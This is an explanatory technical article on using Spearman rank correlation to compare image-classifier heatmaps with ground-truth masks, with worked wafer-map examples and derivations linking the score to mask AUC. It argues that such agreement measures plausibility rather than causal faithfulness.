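# Rank correlation between heatmaps and ground-truth masks: what it measures and why it is not a causal test

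## Heatmaps, masks and the two questions asked of them

Rank correlation between a heatmap and a ground-truth mask is a score for explanations of image classifiers. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each of a fixed list of classes (such as cat, dog and goldfish, or healthy and diseased), without giving reasons. An explainer is a second program that gives each pixel a number for its importance to the classifier's output. The array of these numbers, usually shown in colour on top of the picture, is called a heatmap, attribution map, saliency map or explanation map. A mask is an array of the same size, with a 1 for every pixel someone judges relevant and a 0 for every other pixel. The score measures how well the heatmap agrees with the mask.

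Factories cut chips, called dies, from a disc called a silicon wafer. Each die passes or fails an electrical test, and a wafer map is a picture of the results across the wafer. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, resize these maps to 64 by 64 pixels, with each pixel marked as background, passing die or failing die. People have sorted the maps into nine classes by the shape the failures form, including "Center" (a clump in the middle), "Donut" (a ring around a working middle), "Scratch" (a thin line) and "None" (no pattern).

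Suppose a classifier receives a map with a clump of failures in the middle and returns "Center" with high probability. The heatmap for that answer consists of 4,096 numbers, and the mask consists of 4,096 zeros and ones, with the ones marking the failing dies. If the heatmap is bright in the middle and dark elsewhere, most people will say it looks right. How far to trust that impression depends partly on how the heatmap was computed.

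### How explainers produce a heatmap

The simplest method is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square across the picture, ran the classifier again at each position, and recorded the probability of the correct class. Where the probability falls, the covered patch mattered. (Their reason for doing it was to find out whether a network identifies the object or merely uses its surroundings, which is very close to the question here.)

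*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) darkens many regions of a picture at once. It draws a small random grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the picture, multiplies the two, and records the classifier's confidence in the result. It repeats this with a new random grid many times. Ignoring the blurred edges of the dark regions, a pixel's score is the average confidence over the trials that kept the pixel, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of such methods, describes it.

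Integrated gradients goes inside the network. A gradient tells how fast the output would move if one pixel changed very slightly, and at the finished picture it can be zero even for a pixel that matters, because the output has already levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore start from a blank baseline $x'$, usually a black image, fade up to the real picture $x$, and add up the gradients of the output $F$ along the way:

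$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores of all pixels then sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the total change in output from the black image to the real one. Because of the factor in front, a pixel that is already black scores exactly zero however the network uses it, which matters for pictures like wafer maps.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, whose later layers hold a stack of small grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) weight each feature map by the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all positions. They add up the weighted maps, set negative values to zero and stretch the result to the size of the picture. The stretching can be drastic, because the feature maps in the last convolutional layer of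 the VGG network they used are only 14 by 14.

Attention rollout is a method for transformers, networks that process an image by splitting it into patches and passing information between them, layer by layer, according to numbers called attention weights. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced the method for text. It averages each layer's attention matrix over the layer's parallel "heads", averages the result equally with the identity matrix because some information bypasses the attention step, and multiplies the matrices of successive layers together. In an image model, the row of the product for the classification token gives one number per patch. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, records the method's later extension to vision models.

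These numbers have no common unit. A RISE score is an average probability, an integrated-gradients score is a signed share of a change in output, and a rollout score is a share of routed attention that doesn't depend on which class the network chose. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution in reading rollout scores, because treating attention weights as a flow of information takes many simplifying assumptions. So it makes little sense to compare a brightness of 0.4 from one explainer with 0.4 from another. But we can compare how the explainers rank the pixels, which is a large part of the appeal of a rank correlation.

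### Where masks come from

Some masks are expert outlines, which are slow and expensive to make. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 3,064 brain-scan slices from 233 patients, in which experienced radiologists outlined the tumour on each slice. MVTec AD is a collection of 5,354 photographs of things like carpet, leather and metal nuts, with the defects marked pixel by pixel.

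A bounding box is a rectangle around the object. It takes less work to draw than an exact outline, and the large public photo collections include many of them. However, everything inside the rectangle counts as relevant, so a box around a diagonal scratch on a wafer would contain mostly working dies.

Researchers can also build the images themselves, so they know the mask without having to draw it. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) paste filled or empty circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and use the pixels of the shape as the mask. They draw the backgrounds from the same pool for every class, so that nothing in the background predicts the class. They build these images because ordinary photographs have no true explanation mask. What explains an output depends on what the particular network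 learned, which nobody knows beforehand.

The wafer mask is odder than any of these because it is taken directly from the input, with a 1 for every failing die. It includes stray failures near the rim that have nothing to do with the clump in the middle. It also leaves out working dies that clearly bear on the label. "Donut" differs from "Center" because the dies in the middle of the ring work, and the mask marks those dies 0. A classifier that tells the two apart perfectly, for good reasons, would have to use pixels outside the mask.

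### Does the heatmap lie on the region, and do the pixels matter?

Localisation is the spatial agreement between a heatmap and a mask. Ways to measure it include checking whether the brightest pixel falls inside the mask (the "pointing game"), calculating the share of total brightness that lies inside, and computing the rank correlation over all pixels. For some purposes, localisation is the only goal. For example, someone who has photographs with labels but no boxes may want to use a heatmap to find the object, and the heatmap succeeds if it falls on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues treat locating the target class as one mark of a good visual explanation, and they test Grad-CAM for it.

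They also test Grad-CAM separately for faithfulness, which they define as the ability to "accurately explain the function learned by the model". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, whose terms are now widely used outside NLP, require an explanation to reflect the model's true reasoning process. Both definitions are hard to apply because nobody can read that process directly and compare the heatmap with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, likewise notes that researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

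For heatmaps there is a fairly natural proxy. A heatmap amounts to a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, and one can test such a claim by erasing the parts that supposedly matter and running the model again. This gives the narrower sense that the word has from here on. Faithfulness is the degree to which a heatmap's ranking matches what changes the model's output when someone alters the input in a stated way. (Deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add pixels in the heatmap's order, are the usual way of measuring it.)

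A faithfulness test has to state how it alters the input. On a wafer map, setting a failing die to zero turns it into background, as if the disc had a hole there, while setting it to the value of a passing die turns it into a working chip. The classifier may well respond differently to these two changes, so a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which one produced it.

A more basic concern is whether a heatmap can be faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that testing heatmaps this way assumes that parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they don't necessarily endorse. It presumably fails for a "Donut" wafer, where the working middle counts as evidence only because there is a ring around it. A heatmap can't represent that dependence because it gives each pixel a single number. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is,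 and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question.

A heatmap can be faithful to the model without being well localised, and the reverse is also possible. In an invented but plausible example, most of a factory's central failures happen on one product, whose wafers have a slightly different outline after their maps are resized to 64 by 64. A network trained on these maps could learn to answer "Center" from the outline. That would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't what people mean by the label. A heatmap that is bright along the rim would then be faithful but badly localised, while one that is bright on the clump in the middle would be well localised but wrong about the model. Comparing the two heatmaps with the mask would not show which one is faithful.

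### Plausibility

A third term, plausibility, describes how reasonable a heatmap or other explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg took the term from earlier work, but their 2020 paper is usually cited for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness because they argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this was dangerous. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they added that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's answer is correct.

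They illustrate the gap with a made-up explainer for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it would make better decisions, because they could tell from a silly-looking heatmap that the answer is bad. Yet every heatmap is false as an account of what the model did, so usefulness to a person doesn't establish faithfulness either.

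Two of their guidelines apply to masks. One is that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation, because people who could already tell how the model works would not need an explanation. The other is that such tests should not involve labels provided by humans, because those labels reflect human expectations about what the model *should* do. A radiologist's outline of a tumour is such a label. By that standard, a mask score measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because it still relies on human judgement, made when someone drew the mask rather than when someone looked at the heatmap.

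A heatmap with a smooth blob somewhere near the defect may look good but score poorly against a tight mask, while one with an ugly scatter of dots may score well. A mask is much better evidence of what a competent model must have used when the images are synthetic and their backgrounds carry no information about the class.

### What people do with a heatmap

This distinction matters because people want to use heatmaps to make practical decisions. Sundararajan and colleagues apply integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and they expect specialists to use the heatmaps to build trust in the network and to settle borderline grades. Jia and colleagues want heatmaps to help factory engineers verify that a classifier relies on real evidence of defects.

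In each case the user sees a bright spot on the lesion or the defect and concludes that the model uses the lesion or the defect. The user can easily go on to expect the model to keep working on next month's patients or a new product line. But the first conclusion is justified only if the heatmap is faithful, and a heatmap in the right place may not be. If the network relies on a shortcut, the user will be reassured until the shortcut stops working. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

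A correct heatmap can also be mistaken for a bad one. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour happens to have a small cross at the bottom, and the network learns to detect the cross. A heatmap that highlights the cross is correct, and it is the only thing that could have alerted a doctor to the problem. But a doctor who expects to see the tumour highlighted will judge the heatmap bad, and it will also score badly against a mask of the tumour.

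## How rank correlation with a yes/no mask works

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, such as two judges' rankings of the same skaters. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. A mask makes a poor ranking because it has only two places, "relevant" and "not relevant", and thousands of pixels may tie for each. These ties cause most of the odd behaviour of the mask correlation.

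### The calculation

The two arrays need the same number of pixels, so the first step is usually to stretch the heatmap to the size of the mask. The next step is to flatten each array into one long list, row by row, so that the same position in both lists refers to the same pixel. This discards the information about which pixels were neighbours. The third step is to replace the heatmap's values with ranks, from 1 for the darkest pixel to $n$ for the brightest. Tied pixels share the average of their ranks, so two pixels tied for 6th and 7th place both get 6.5. The last step is to compute the ordinary linear (Pearson) correlation between the ranks and the zeros and ones of the mask.

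Spearman's method also ranks the mask, but this doesn't change the correlation. If $m$ of the $n$ pixels lie inside the mask, the zeros all get the average of the lowest $n-m$ ranks, and the ones all get the average of the highest $m$. Ranking therefore puts the two mask values $n/2$ apart instead of 1 apart, which doesn't affect a linear correlation. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook on insurance data, derives the same gap from the tied-rank formula for yes/no variables.

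### Why the result is a rescaled mask AUC

Suppose first that no two pixels of the heatmap have the same value. Write $R_i$ for the rank of pixel $i$, $M_i$ for its mask value, and $p = m/n$ for the mask fraction. The ranks are the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, so their mean is $(n+1)/2$ and their variance is $(n^2-1)/12$, whatever the heatmap looks like. The mask has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Only the covariance depends on where the heatmap is bright, and it comes to

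$$\operatorname{cov}(R,M) = p\left(\bar R_{\text{in}} - \frac{n+1}{2}\right),$$

where $\bar R_{\text{in}}$ is the average rank of the pixels inside the mask. So the heatmap affects the score only through this one average.

The average rank inside the mask is also a count of contests won. Pair every pixel inside the mask with every pixel outside it, which makes $m(n-m)$ pairs, and let the brighter pixel of each pair win. The mask AUC, $A$, is the share of these contests that the inside pixels win. (AUC stands for area under the curve. Treat the heatmap as a detector, lower its threshold step by step, and plot the share of mask pixels caught against the share of other pixels caught by mistake. The area under that curve equals $A$.)

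A pixel's rank is one more than the number of pixels darker than it. Add up the ranks of all the mask pixels, and the total contains $m(m+1)/2$ from mask pixels being compared with themselves and each other, plus one for every win over an outside pixel. Dividing by $m$ gives

$$\bar R_{\text{in}} = \frac{m+1}{2} + (n-m)A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar R_{\text{in}} - \frac{n+1}{2} = n(1-p)\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

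Put this into the covariance, divide by the two standard deviations, and the mask correlation is

$$\rho = \sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}\;\left(A-\tfrac12\right)\frac{n}{\sqrt{n^2-1}}.$$

The last factor hardly matters. It is 1.002 for an image of 16 pixels, and for a wafer map of 4,096 pixels it differs from 1 only in the eighth decimal place. Without it, the mask correlation is the mask AUC, shifted so that chance falls at 0 and multiplied by a number that depends only on the size of the mask. For a heatmap without ties, the mask correlation therefore adds no information to the mask AUC.

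Statisticians have known this for other kinds of data. Dey and Zipunnikov (2019), in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula*, prove that Spearman's correlation and the AUC are linearly related whenever one variable is binary and the other continuous. (Their constants look different because they use a definition of Spearman's correlation that does not divide by the standard deviations of the ranks.)

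### A 4 by 4 example

Take an image of 16 pixels whose mask covers the four pixels in the middle, shown in bold. The numbers are the heatmap's ranks.

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&9&5&1\\11&\mathbf{16}&\mathbf{13}&6\\14&\mathbf{15}&\mathbf{8}&10\\2&12&7&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The 4 pixels inside the mask and the 12 outside form 4 × 12 = 48 pairs. The mask pixels ranked 16 and 15 are above all 12 outside pixels. The mask pixel ranked 13 is above 11 of them, all except the one ranked 14, and the mask pixel ranked 8 is above 7. The mask pixel is therefore ranked higher in 42 of the 48 pairs, which gives a mask AUC of 0.875.

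The mask fraction is 0.25, so $\sqrt{12 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} = 1.5$, and the mask correlation is 1.5 × 0.375 × 1.002 = 0.564. Computing the correlation from its definition gives the same answer. The average rank is 13 inside the mask and 8.5 overall, so the covariance is 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.125. The standard deviations are 4.610 for the ranks and 0.433 for the mask, so the correlation is 1.125 / (4.610 × 0.433) = 0.564.

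The highest possible correlation in this example is 0.751. The heatmap would reach it if the four mask pixels held ranks 13 to 16, which would put every relevant pixel above every irrelevant one and give a mask AUC of 1. The actual correlation of 0.564 is three-quarters of the way from chance to that maximum, so it is a better score than it might seem to someone used to calling such correlations moderate.

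### The ceiling

A heatmap with no tied values scores highest when $A = 1$, and for any image of realistic size that maximum is $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$.

| Mask fraction | Highest possible mask correlation | Mask correlation when the mask AUC is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The ceiling is the same for a mask and its complement, so it is also 0.52 for a mask covering 90% of the image. The lowest possible score is the negative of the ceiling.

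A mask correlation of 0.17 may therefore be a perfect result or a weak one, depending on the size of the mask. Many defects and tumours take up a few per cent of the picture or less, so this ambiguity is probably usual. Mesfioui, Trufin and Zuyderhoff, in *Bounds on Spearman’s rho when at least one random variable is discrete*, make the same point about discrete data in general, where a small positive value can indicate strong dependence if it is close to the highest attainable value.

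The ceiling exists because a ranking with $n$ places can't match one with two. *Rank-Biserial Correlation* (Cureton, 1956) defines a coefficient that still runs from −1 to 1 despite this mismatch. It is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the largest value that difference can take. In the 4 by 4 example that is (42 − 6)/48 = 0.75. When there are no ties, the coefficient equals $2A - 1$, where $A$ is the mask AUC, and it also equals the mask correlation divided by its ceiling. A reader can therefore calculate the mask AUC from a published mask correlation and the mask fraction, provided the heatmap had few ties.

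Some correlations shrink more slowly than Spearman's when one of the two groups is small. Dey and Zipunnikov assume that two normally distributed variables underlie the data, one of which has been split into yes and no, and estimate the correlation between them. For an AUC of 0.8, their correlation falls from 0.6 when half the cases are "yes" to 0.4 when one in a hundred is, while Spearman's correlation with the mask falls from 0.52 to 0.10.

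### Ties and blank heatmaps

Equal values are common in heatmaps. Grad-CAM sets everything negative to zero, which can leave large areas tied, and some explainers give one score to a whole patch. Ties shrink the variance of the ranks, and since that variance sits in the denominator, they push the correlation up. If $f_k$ is the share of all pixels that belong to the $k$-th group of equal values (a pixel with a value of its own counts as a group of one), the exact formula is

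$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}\,\left(A-\tfrac12\right)}{\sqrt{1-\sum_k f_k^3}},$$

with a tied contest counting as half a win in $A$.

Two heatmaps can both rank every mask pixel above every other pixel and still get different scores. Suppose the mask covers a tenth of the image. A heatmap that copies the mask has one value inside it and another outside, so its groups of tied pixels have shares 0.1 and 0.9, the sum of their cubes is 0.73, and the score is exactly 1. A heatmap that separates the pixels equally well but gives each one its own value scores 0.52.

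Nearly all of the difference comes from the pixels outside the mask. A heatmap that is zero everywhere outside and varied inside scores 0.998, while one that is constant inside and varied outside scores 0.52. So the continuous heatmap scores lower because it ranks pixels that have the same mask value. Numerical noise too small to see can therefore lower the score sharply. Adding differences in the ninth decimal place to a background of exact zeros drops a perfect heatmap from 0.998 to 0.52. Rounding the heatmap before ranking it prevents this.

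Ties can even raise the mask correlation of a heatmap that has become worse. If we reduce the heatmap in the 4 by 4 example to black and white, with the four brightest pixels white, three of the white pixels lie in the mask and one (the pixel ranked 14) does not. The mask AUC falls from 0.875 to 0.833 because the order within each group is lost, but the mask correlation rises from 0.564 to 0.667. Mask correlation therefore tends to favour an explainer that produces a few flat regions over one that produces a smooth map, so mask AUC is a safer choice for comparing them. *Spearman’s rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) treats a related problem, the attainable range of the correlation when either variable has a large share of exact zeros, by separating the zero from the positive cases.

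Cureton's coefficient does not always solve the problem either, because it corrects for ties that straddle the boundary between the two groups. If a heatmap has one bright pixel inside a four-pixel mask and is black everywhere else, the other three mask pixels tie with every pixel outside the mask. Cureton's correction lowers the largest possible total to allow for these ties, so the heatmap scores a perfect 1. Its mask AUC is 0.625, which seems a fairer score for a heatmap that highlighted one of the four relevant pixels.

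The mask correlation is undefined for a constant heatmap, because the ranks have zero variance and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Python's SciPy library issues a warning in this case and returns "not a number". An empty mask has the same effect. A constant heatmap still has a mask AUC of 0.5, because every comparison between a pixel inside the mask and one outside it is a tie.

Jia and colleagues found that Grad-CAM often returned an all-zero map for wafers without a defect pattern, particularly on DenseNet121, one of the convolutional networks they tested. They average the mask correlation over 594 images for each type of network, but their description of the score doesn't include a rule for blank maps. If a tenth of the heatmaps are blank and the others average 0.30, leaving the blanks out gives an average of 0.30, while counting them as zero gives 0.27. Leaving them out also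 rewards an explainer for returning blank maps on difficult images.

### Signs, background and averages

Several seemingly minor choices change the result, including whether to rank pixels by their signed scores or by absolute value. Integrated gradients and some other explainers give negative scores to pixels that count against the class. A signed ranking puts those pixels at the bottom, below pixels that have no effect, while a ranking by absolute value puts the strongly negative ones near the top. Suppose a mask contains two pixels, with scores 0.8 and −0.7, and the two pixels outside it have scores 0.1 and −0.05. In the signed ranking, the 0.8 pixel ranks above both outside pixels and the −0.7 pixel ranks below both, so the mask AUC is 0.5, which is chance. Ranking by absolute value raises the AUC to 1.

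The signed ranking is suited to testing whether the mask contains evidence *for* the class, and the unsigned ranking to testing whether it contains evidence in either direction. Papers should specify which they use. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) instead scores positive and negative evidence separately. It arranges four photographs in a 2 by 2 mosaic, two of them from the class to be explained. Positive importance on those two counts as correct and negative importance as a miss. On the other two, positive importance counts as a false alarm and negative importance as a correct rejection. Only explainers that produce negative values can receive the full set of scores. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so it receives only a precision score.

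The score also depends on whether empty background is included. A round wafer that just fits into a square image leaves about 21% of the square empty, and the mask marks all of that 0. Suppose a tenth of the dies fail, and a heatmap is zero off the wafer and pure positive noise on it. Across the dies alone, the mask AUC is 0.5 and the correlation is 0. Across the whole square, every failing die also ranks above the empty corners, so the mask AUC rises to 0.62 and the correlation to 0.11. This increase reflects only the fact that defects occur on wafers. If the heatmap were brighter off the wafer than on it, the correlation would be −0.11.

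Integrated gradients gives black pixels a score of zero, so the empty corners outside the wafer rank above every die with a negative score in a signed ranking, and at the bottom in an unsigned one. Jia and colleagues measure the heatmap's stability under small image shifts only on the wafer itself, but they don't say whether they also left the corners out of the mask correlation.

The maximum correlation for each image depends on its mask fraction, so averaging correlations over images mixes different ceilings. Suppose a test set contains a thin scratch covering 2% of its image and a large defect covering half of its image. An explainer that is perfect on the scratch and at chance on the large defect has correlations of 0.24 and 0, with a mean of 0.12. Another that is at chance on the scratch and perfect on the large defect has correlations of 0 and 0.87, with a mean of 0.43. Both have an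 average mask AUC of 0.75.

Without ties, averaging mask correlations amounts to taking a weighted average of mask AUCs, with the largest weights on masks that cover about half the image. There is no obvious reason to want those weights. They do less harm when comparing two explainers on the same images, because the ceilings are the same for both, but the example shows that they can still determine which one scores higher. Comparing classes or datasets whose masks differ in size is much riskier. Averaging the mask AUCs directly avoids the problem, as does reporting results separately for small and large masks.

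### Could the score be chance?

SciPy returns every correlation with a p-value, which is meant to be the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two lists were unrelated. The usual p-value is nearly useless for heatmaps because it is calculated as if every ordering of the pixels were equally likely by chance. If that were true, chance correlations on a 4,096-pixel image would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.016, and any correlation beyond about 0.03 would count as significant at the 5% level.

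But neighbouring pixels are not independent, because defects form clumps and heatmaps form blobs. A single blob can add many wins or many losses at once, depending on whether it happens to land on a clump, so chance correlations vary far more than the formula implies.

Enlarging a heatmap makes this worse, because it adds pixels but no information. In Jia and colleagues' study, the vision transformer divides each wafer map into 256 patches, so its rollout map contains at most 256 different numbers before it is enlarged to 4,096 pixels. Treating the patches as the sample, instead of the pixels, would raise the standard deviation under chance from 0.016 to 0.063. The final stage of Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps its features in a spatial grid, measures 2 by 2, so its Grad-CAM map consists of four numbers interpolated smoothly over the wafer. Almost every pixel may then have its own value,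 and the software cannot detect that these values came from only four numbers. Four numbers can be arranged in only 24 ways, so even the best arrangement has a one-sided p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04.

A better test uses a chance distribution built from heatmaps as blobby as the real one. Region permutation cuts the heatmap into blocks, shuffles them, recomputes the correlation with the mask, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled heatmaps whose correlation is at least as high as the original's. The blocks have to be larger than a typical blob, or the shuffling will break up the blobs.

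One can also rank regions instead of pixels. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) do this in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* to correlate models with one another, without using a mask. They divide each image into regions (a grid, patches that follow edges, or named parts of the brain), average the heatmap within each region, and rank the regions. They then take each region's median rank over a whole test set and use permutation tests to compare the resulting profiles between models. Ranking regions would also suit a mask correlation, and it brings the sample size closer to the amount of information in the heatmap.

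A shifted-map test slides the whole heatmap sideways and up or down by a random amount, wraps whatever leaves one edge round to the opposite edge, and recomputes the score. This preserves blobs of every size, except those the edge cuts in two. The test suits images that look much the same everywhere, such as carpet or leather. On a wafer, it would move the empty corners into the middle of the disc, so rotation seems a better choice. However, rotation can't test a "Center" or "Donut" pattern, which looks nearly the same at every angle.

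None of these tests accounts for patterns that all the images share. If defects usually lie near the middle and an explainer is always bright in the middle, its heatmap will score higher than shifted copies of itself even if it contains nothing specific to the image. The remedy is to score each mask against heatmaps made for *other* images. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) shows how much this can matter when predicting where people look in a photograph. For each of 300 photographs, the paper used a record of where people had looked in a different photograph as the prediction. This scored an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.50 for a uniform map. With a mask fraction of 0.05, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to a mask correlation of 0.14, so on similar data a correlation of 0.14 would not be evidence that the explainer had responded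 to the image.

The image is the natural unit for testing a claim about an explainer in general. Each image gets one score, and the test is whether the scores, or the differences between two explainers, are reliably above the level that heatmaps from other images reach. Even this test can overstate the certainty. Jia and colleagues caution that their 594 deletion-score measurements for each type of network come from only three training runs, so an interval computed from them describes that pool of images and not what a newly trained network would do. The same limitation applies to mask correlations.

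### Other scores for the same comparison

Mask correlation is not the most common way to compare a heatmap with a mask, and most of the alternatives give more weight to the brightest pixels. The pointing game uses only the brightest pixel. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total brightness that falls inside the mask. For a mask of K pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the share of the heatmap's K brightest pixels that fall inside the mask. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) introduced the mass and rank accuracies for computer-drawn scenes in which the relevant objects are known. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, recommends both measures for data with a ground truth.

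The pointing game and mass accuracy are closely related. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) raises every pixel's brightness to a power $\alpha$ before computing the share of the total inside the mask. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the mass accuracy. As $\alpha$ grows, the brightest pixel comes to outweigh all the others, and the result approaches that of the pointing game.

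Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the heatmap into a yes/no map by keeping the pixels above some threshold, then divides the number of pixels in both the kept region and the mask by the number in either. The score depends heavily on the threshold. In the 4 by 4 example, keeping the four brightest pixels gives 3/5 = 0.60. Keeping the brighter half of the image gives 3/9 = 0.33, and no heatmap could score above 4/8 = 0.50 at that threshold. Jia and colleagues report using this threshold for photographs of industrial defects. Karagoz and colleagues tested such scores on drawn shapes and medical scans and found that how much the threshold mattered depended on the score and on whether the heatmap was compact or scattered.

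Average precision doesn't require choosing a threshold. We go down the ranking from the brightest pixel, and at every mask pixel we record the share of pixels so far, including that one, that are in the mask. Average precision is the mean of those shares. In the example, the mask pixels come 1st, 2nd, 4th and 9th, so the shares are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/9, and their average is 0.80. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) uses a simpler related score, the precision at a single cut. When it keeps only the top 1% of pixels, explainers that score individual pixels do comparatively well because their heatmaps are much more selective.

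The table gives each score for the 4 by 4 example. Mass accuracy needs actual brightness values, so the table uses the ranks as brightness.

| Score | Value in the example | Roughly what a random heatmap gets | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask correlation | 0.56 (ceiling 0.75) | 0 | How much brighter one pixel is than another; whether the very brightest pixels are right |
| Mask AUC | 0.875 | 0.5 | The same |
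| Pointing game | 1 | $p$ | Every pixel except the brightest |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.38 | $p$ | How evenly the brightness covers the mask; one bright pixel can be enough |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.75 | $p$ | Order within the top group, and everything below it |
| IoU, keeping the top four | 0.60 | $p/(2-p)$ | Brightness and order on either side of the threshold |
| Average precision | 0.80 | About $p$ | How much brighter one pixel is than another; most of the order among dark pixels |

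A heatmap can have a high mask correlation for its mask size even when its brightest pixels are all outside the mask. Suppose a 4,096-pixel image has a mask of 41 pixels, about 1% of the total, and the heatmap ranks 203 pixels outside the mask first, followed by the 41 mask pixels. Each mask pixel ranks below 203 of the 4,055 pixels outside the mask, so the mask AUC is 0.95. The mask correlation is 0.155, nine-tenths of its maximum for this mask. But the pointing game and relevance rank accuracy scores are both 0, and average precision is 0.09. Someone looking at this heatmap would see a bright region in the wrong place. When the mask is small, there are so many dark, irrelevant pixels that a heatmap can rank the mask above nearly all of them and still get the top of the ranking wrong.

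Mask size also affects the other scores, though in a different way. In the CLEVR-XAI tables, Guided Grad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM with finer detail, has an average relevance rank accuracy of 0.52 over all the questions that the network answered correctly and 0.68 over those with more than 1,000 relevant pixels. Integrated gradients goes from 0.53 to 0.65, so excluding the smaller masks reverses the order of the two explainers.

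### The case for ranks

With all these traps, it is fair to ask why anyone would use ranks. The main reason is that explainers share no common unit. Any strictly increasing change to the heatmap's values leaves the mask correlation and the mask AUC exactly where they were. That covers stretching each map to run from 0 to 1, as Jia and colleagues do with Grad-CAM, and also taking logarithms or adjusting the contrast. (Setting negative values to zero isn't strictly increasing, because it creates ties.)

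Relevance mass accuracy can change even when the ranking of pixels does not. In the 4 by 4 example, squaring every value raises it from 0.38 to 0.48, and multiplying only the brightest pixel by 100 raises it to 0.95. Pixel-level explainers can produce a few extreme values, so a score based on total brightness may depend mainly on where those few fall. The mask correlation also needs no threshold, the choice of which could otherwise determine which explainer scores best.

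The drawback is that ranks reflect only the order of pixel values, not the size of the gaps between them. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that false positives with low values, meaning areas that are faintly lit and shouldn't be, have little effect on the AUC. A pixel outside the mask doesn't lower the score as long as its value is below those of the mask pixels, however slightly. A heatmap with brightness 0.41 inside the mask and 0.40 everywhere else gets the same mask AUC, 1, and the same mask correlation as a heatmap with 1 inside and 0 outside, even though the first would look like a grey rectangle on a fixed brightness scale.

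## Why agreement with a mask is not a causal test

We calculate a mask correlation from two arrays, the heatmap and the mask. The formula doesn't include the model, so if we keep both arrays and replace the model with a different one, the score stays the same. The score therefore implies nothing about the model without a further assumption. The same holds for mask AUC, the pointing game, IoU and every other score that only compares a heatmap with labels.

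A different model would often produce a different heatmap, but many models can share a heatmap, and some maps don't depend on the model at all. For this reason, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) uses an edge detector as a control. An edge detector is a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, and its maps look like those of several explainers although it makes no use of the network. An edge map of a photograph has the same mask correlation whichever classifier it supposedly explains. To infer anything about the model from a heatmap, we need to know that the explainer reflects the model correctly, which is what is in doubt.

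### Two assumptions that would connect the score to the model

If we already know that the heatmap is faithful, its bright pixels are the ones that change the output, and a high score means that these pixels lie in the labelled region. The score then tests the model, which is what a factory engineer or a doctor wants from it. A low score would be a warning that the model may use a shortcut.

If we know that the model uses exactly the masked pixels, the score is a test of the explainer. A faithful heatmap then has to rank those pixels above all the others, so a low score counts against the explainer.

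If the model in the 4 by 4 example used only one of the four masked pixels, a heatmap with a 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else would be perfectly faithful, but its mask correlation would be only 0.447. Even when the model uses all the masked pixels, the score tests only whether the heatmap separates used pixels from unused ones. A heatmap that reverses the order of importance inside the mask scores as well as one that gets the order right.

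Without either assumption, we don't know which cell of this table we are in:

| | Model uses exactly the masked pixels | Model uses other pixels instead |
|---|---|---|
| **Heatmap is faithful** | High score | Low score |
| **Heatmap is unfaithful** | Low score, unless all its errors are inside the mask | High or low score |
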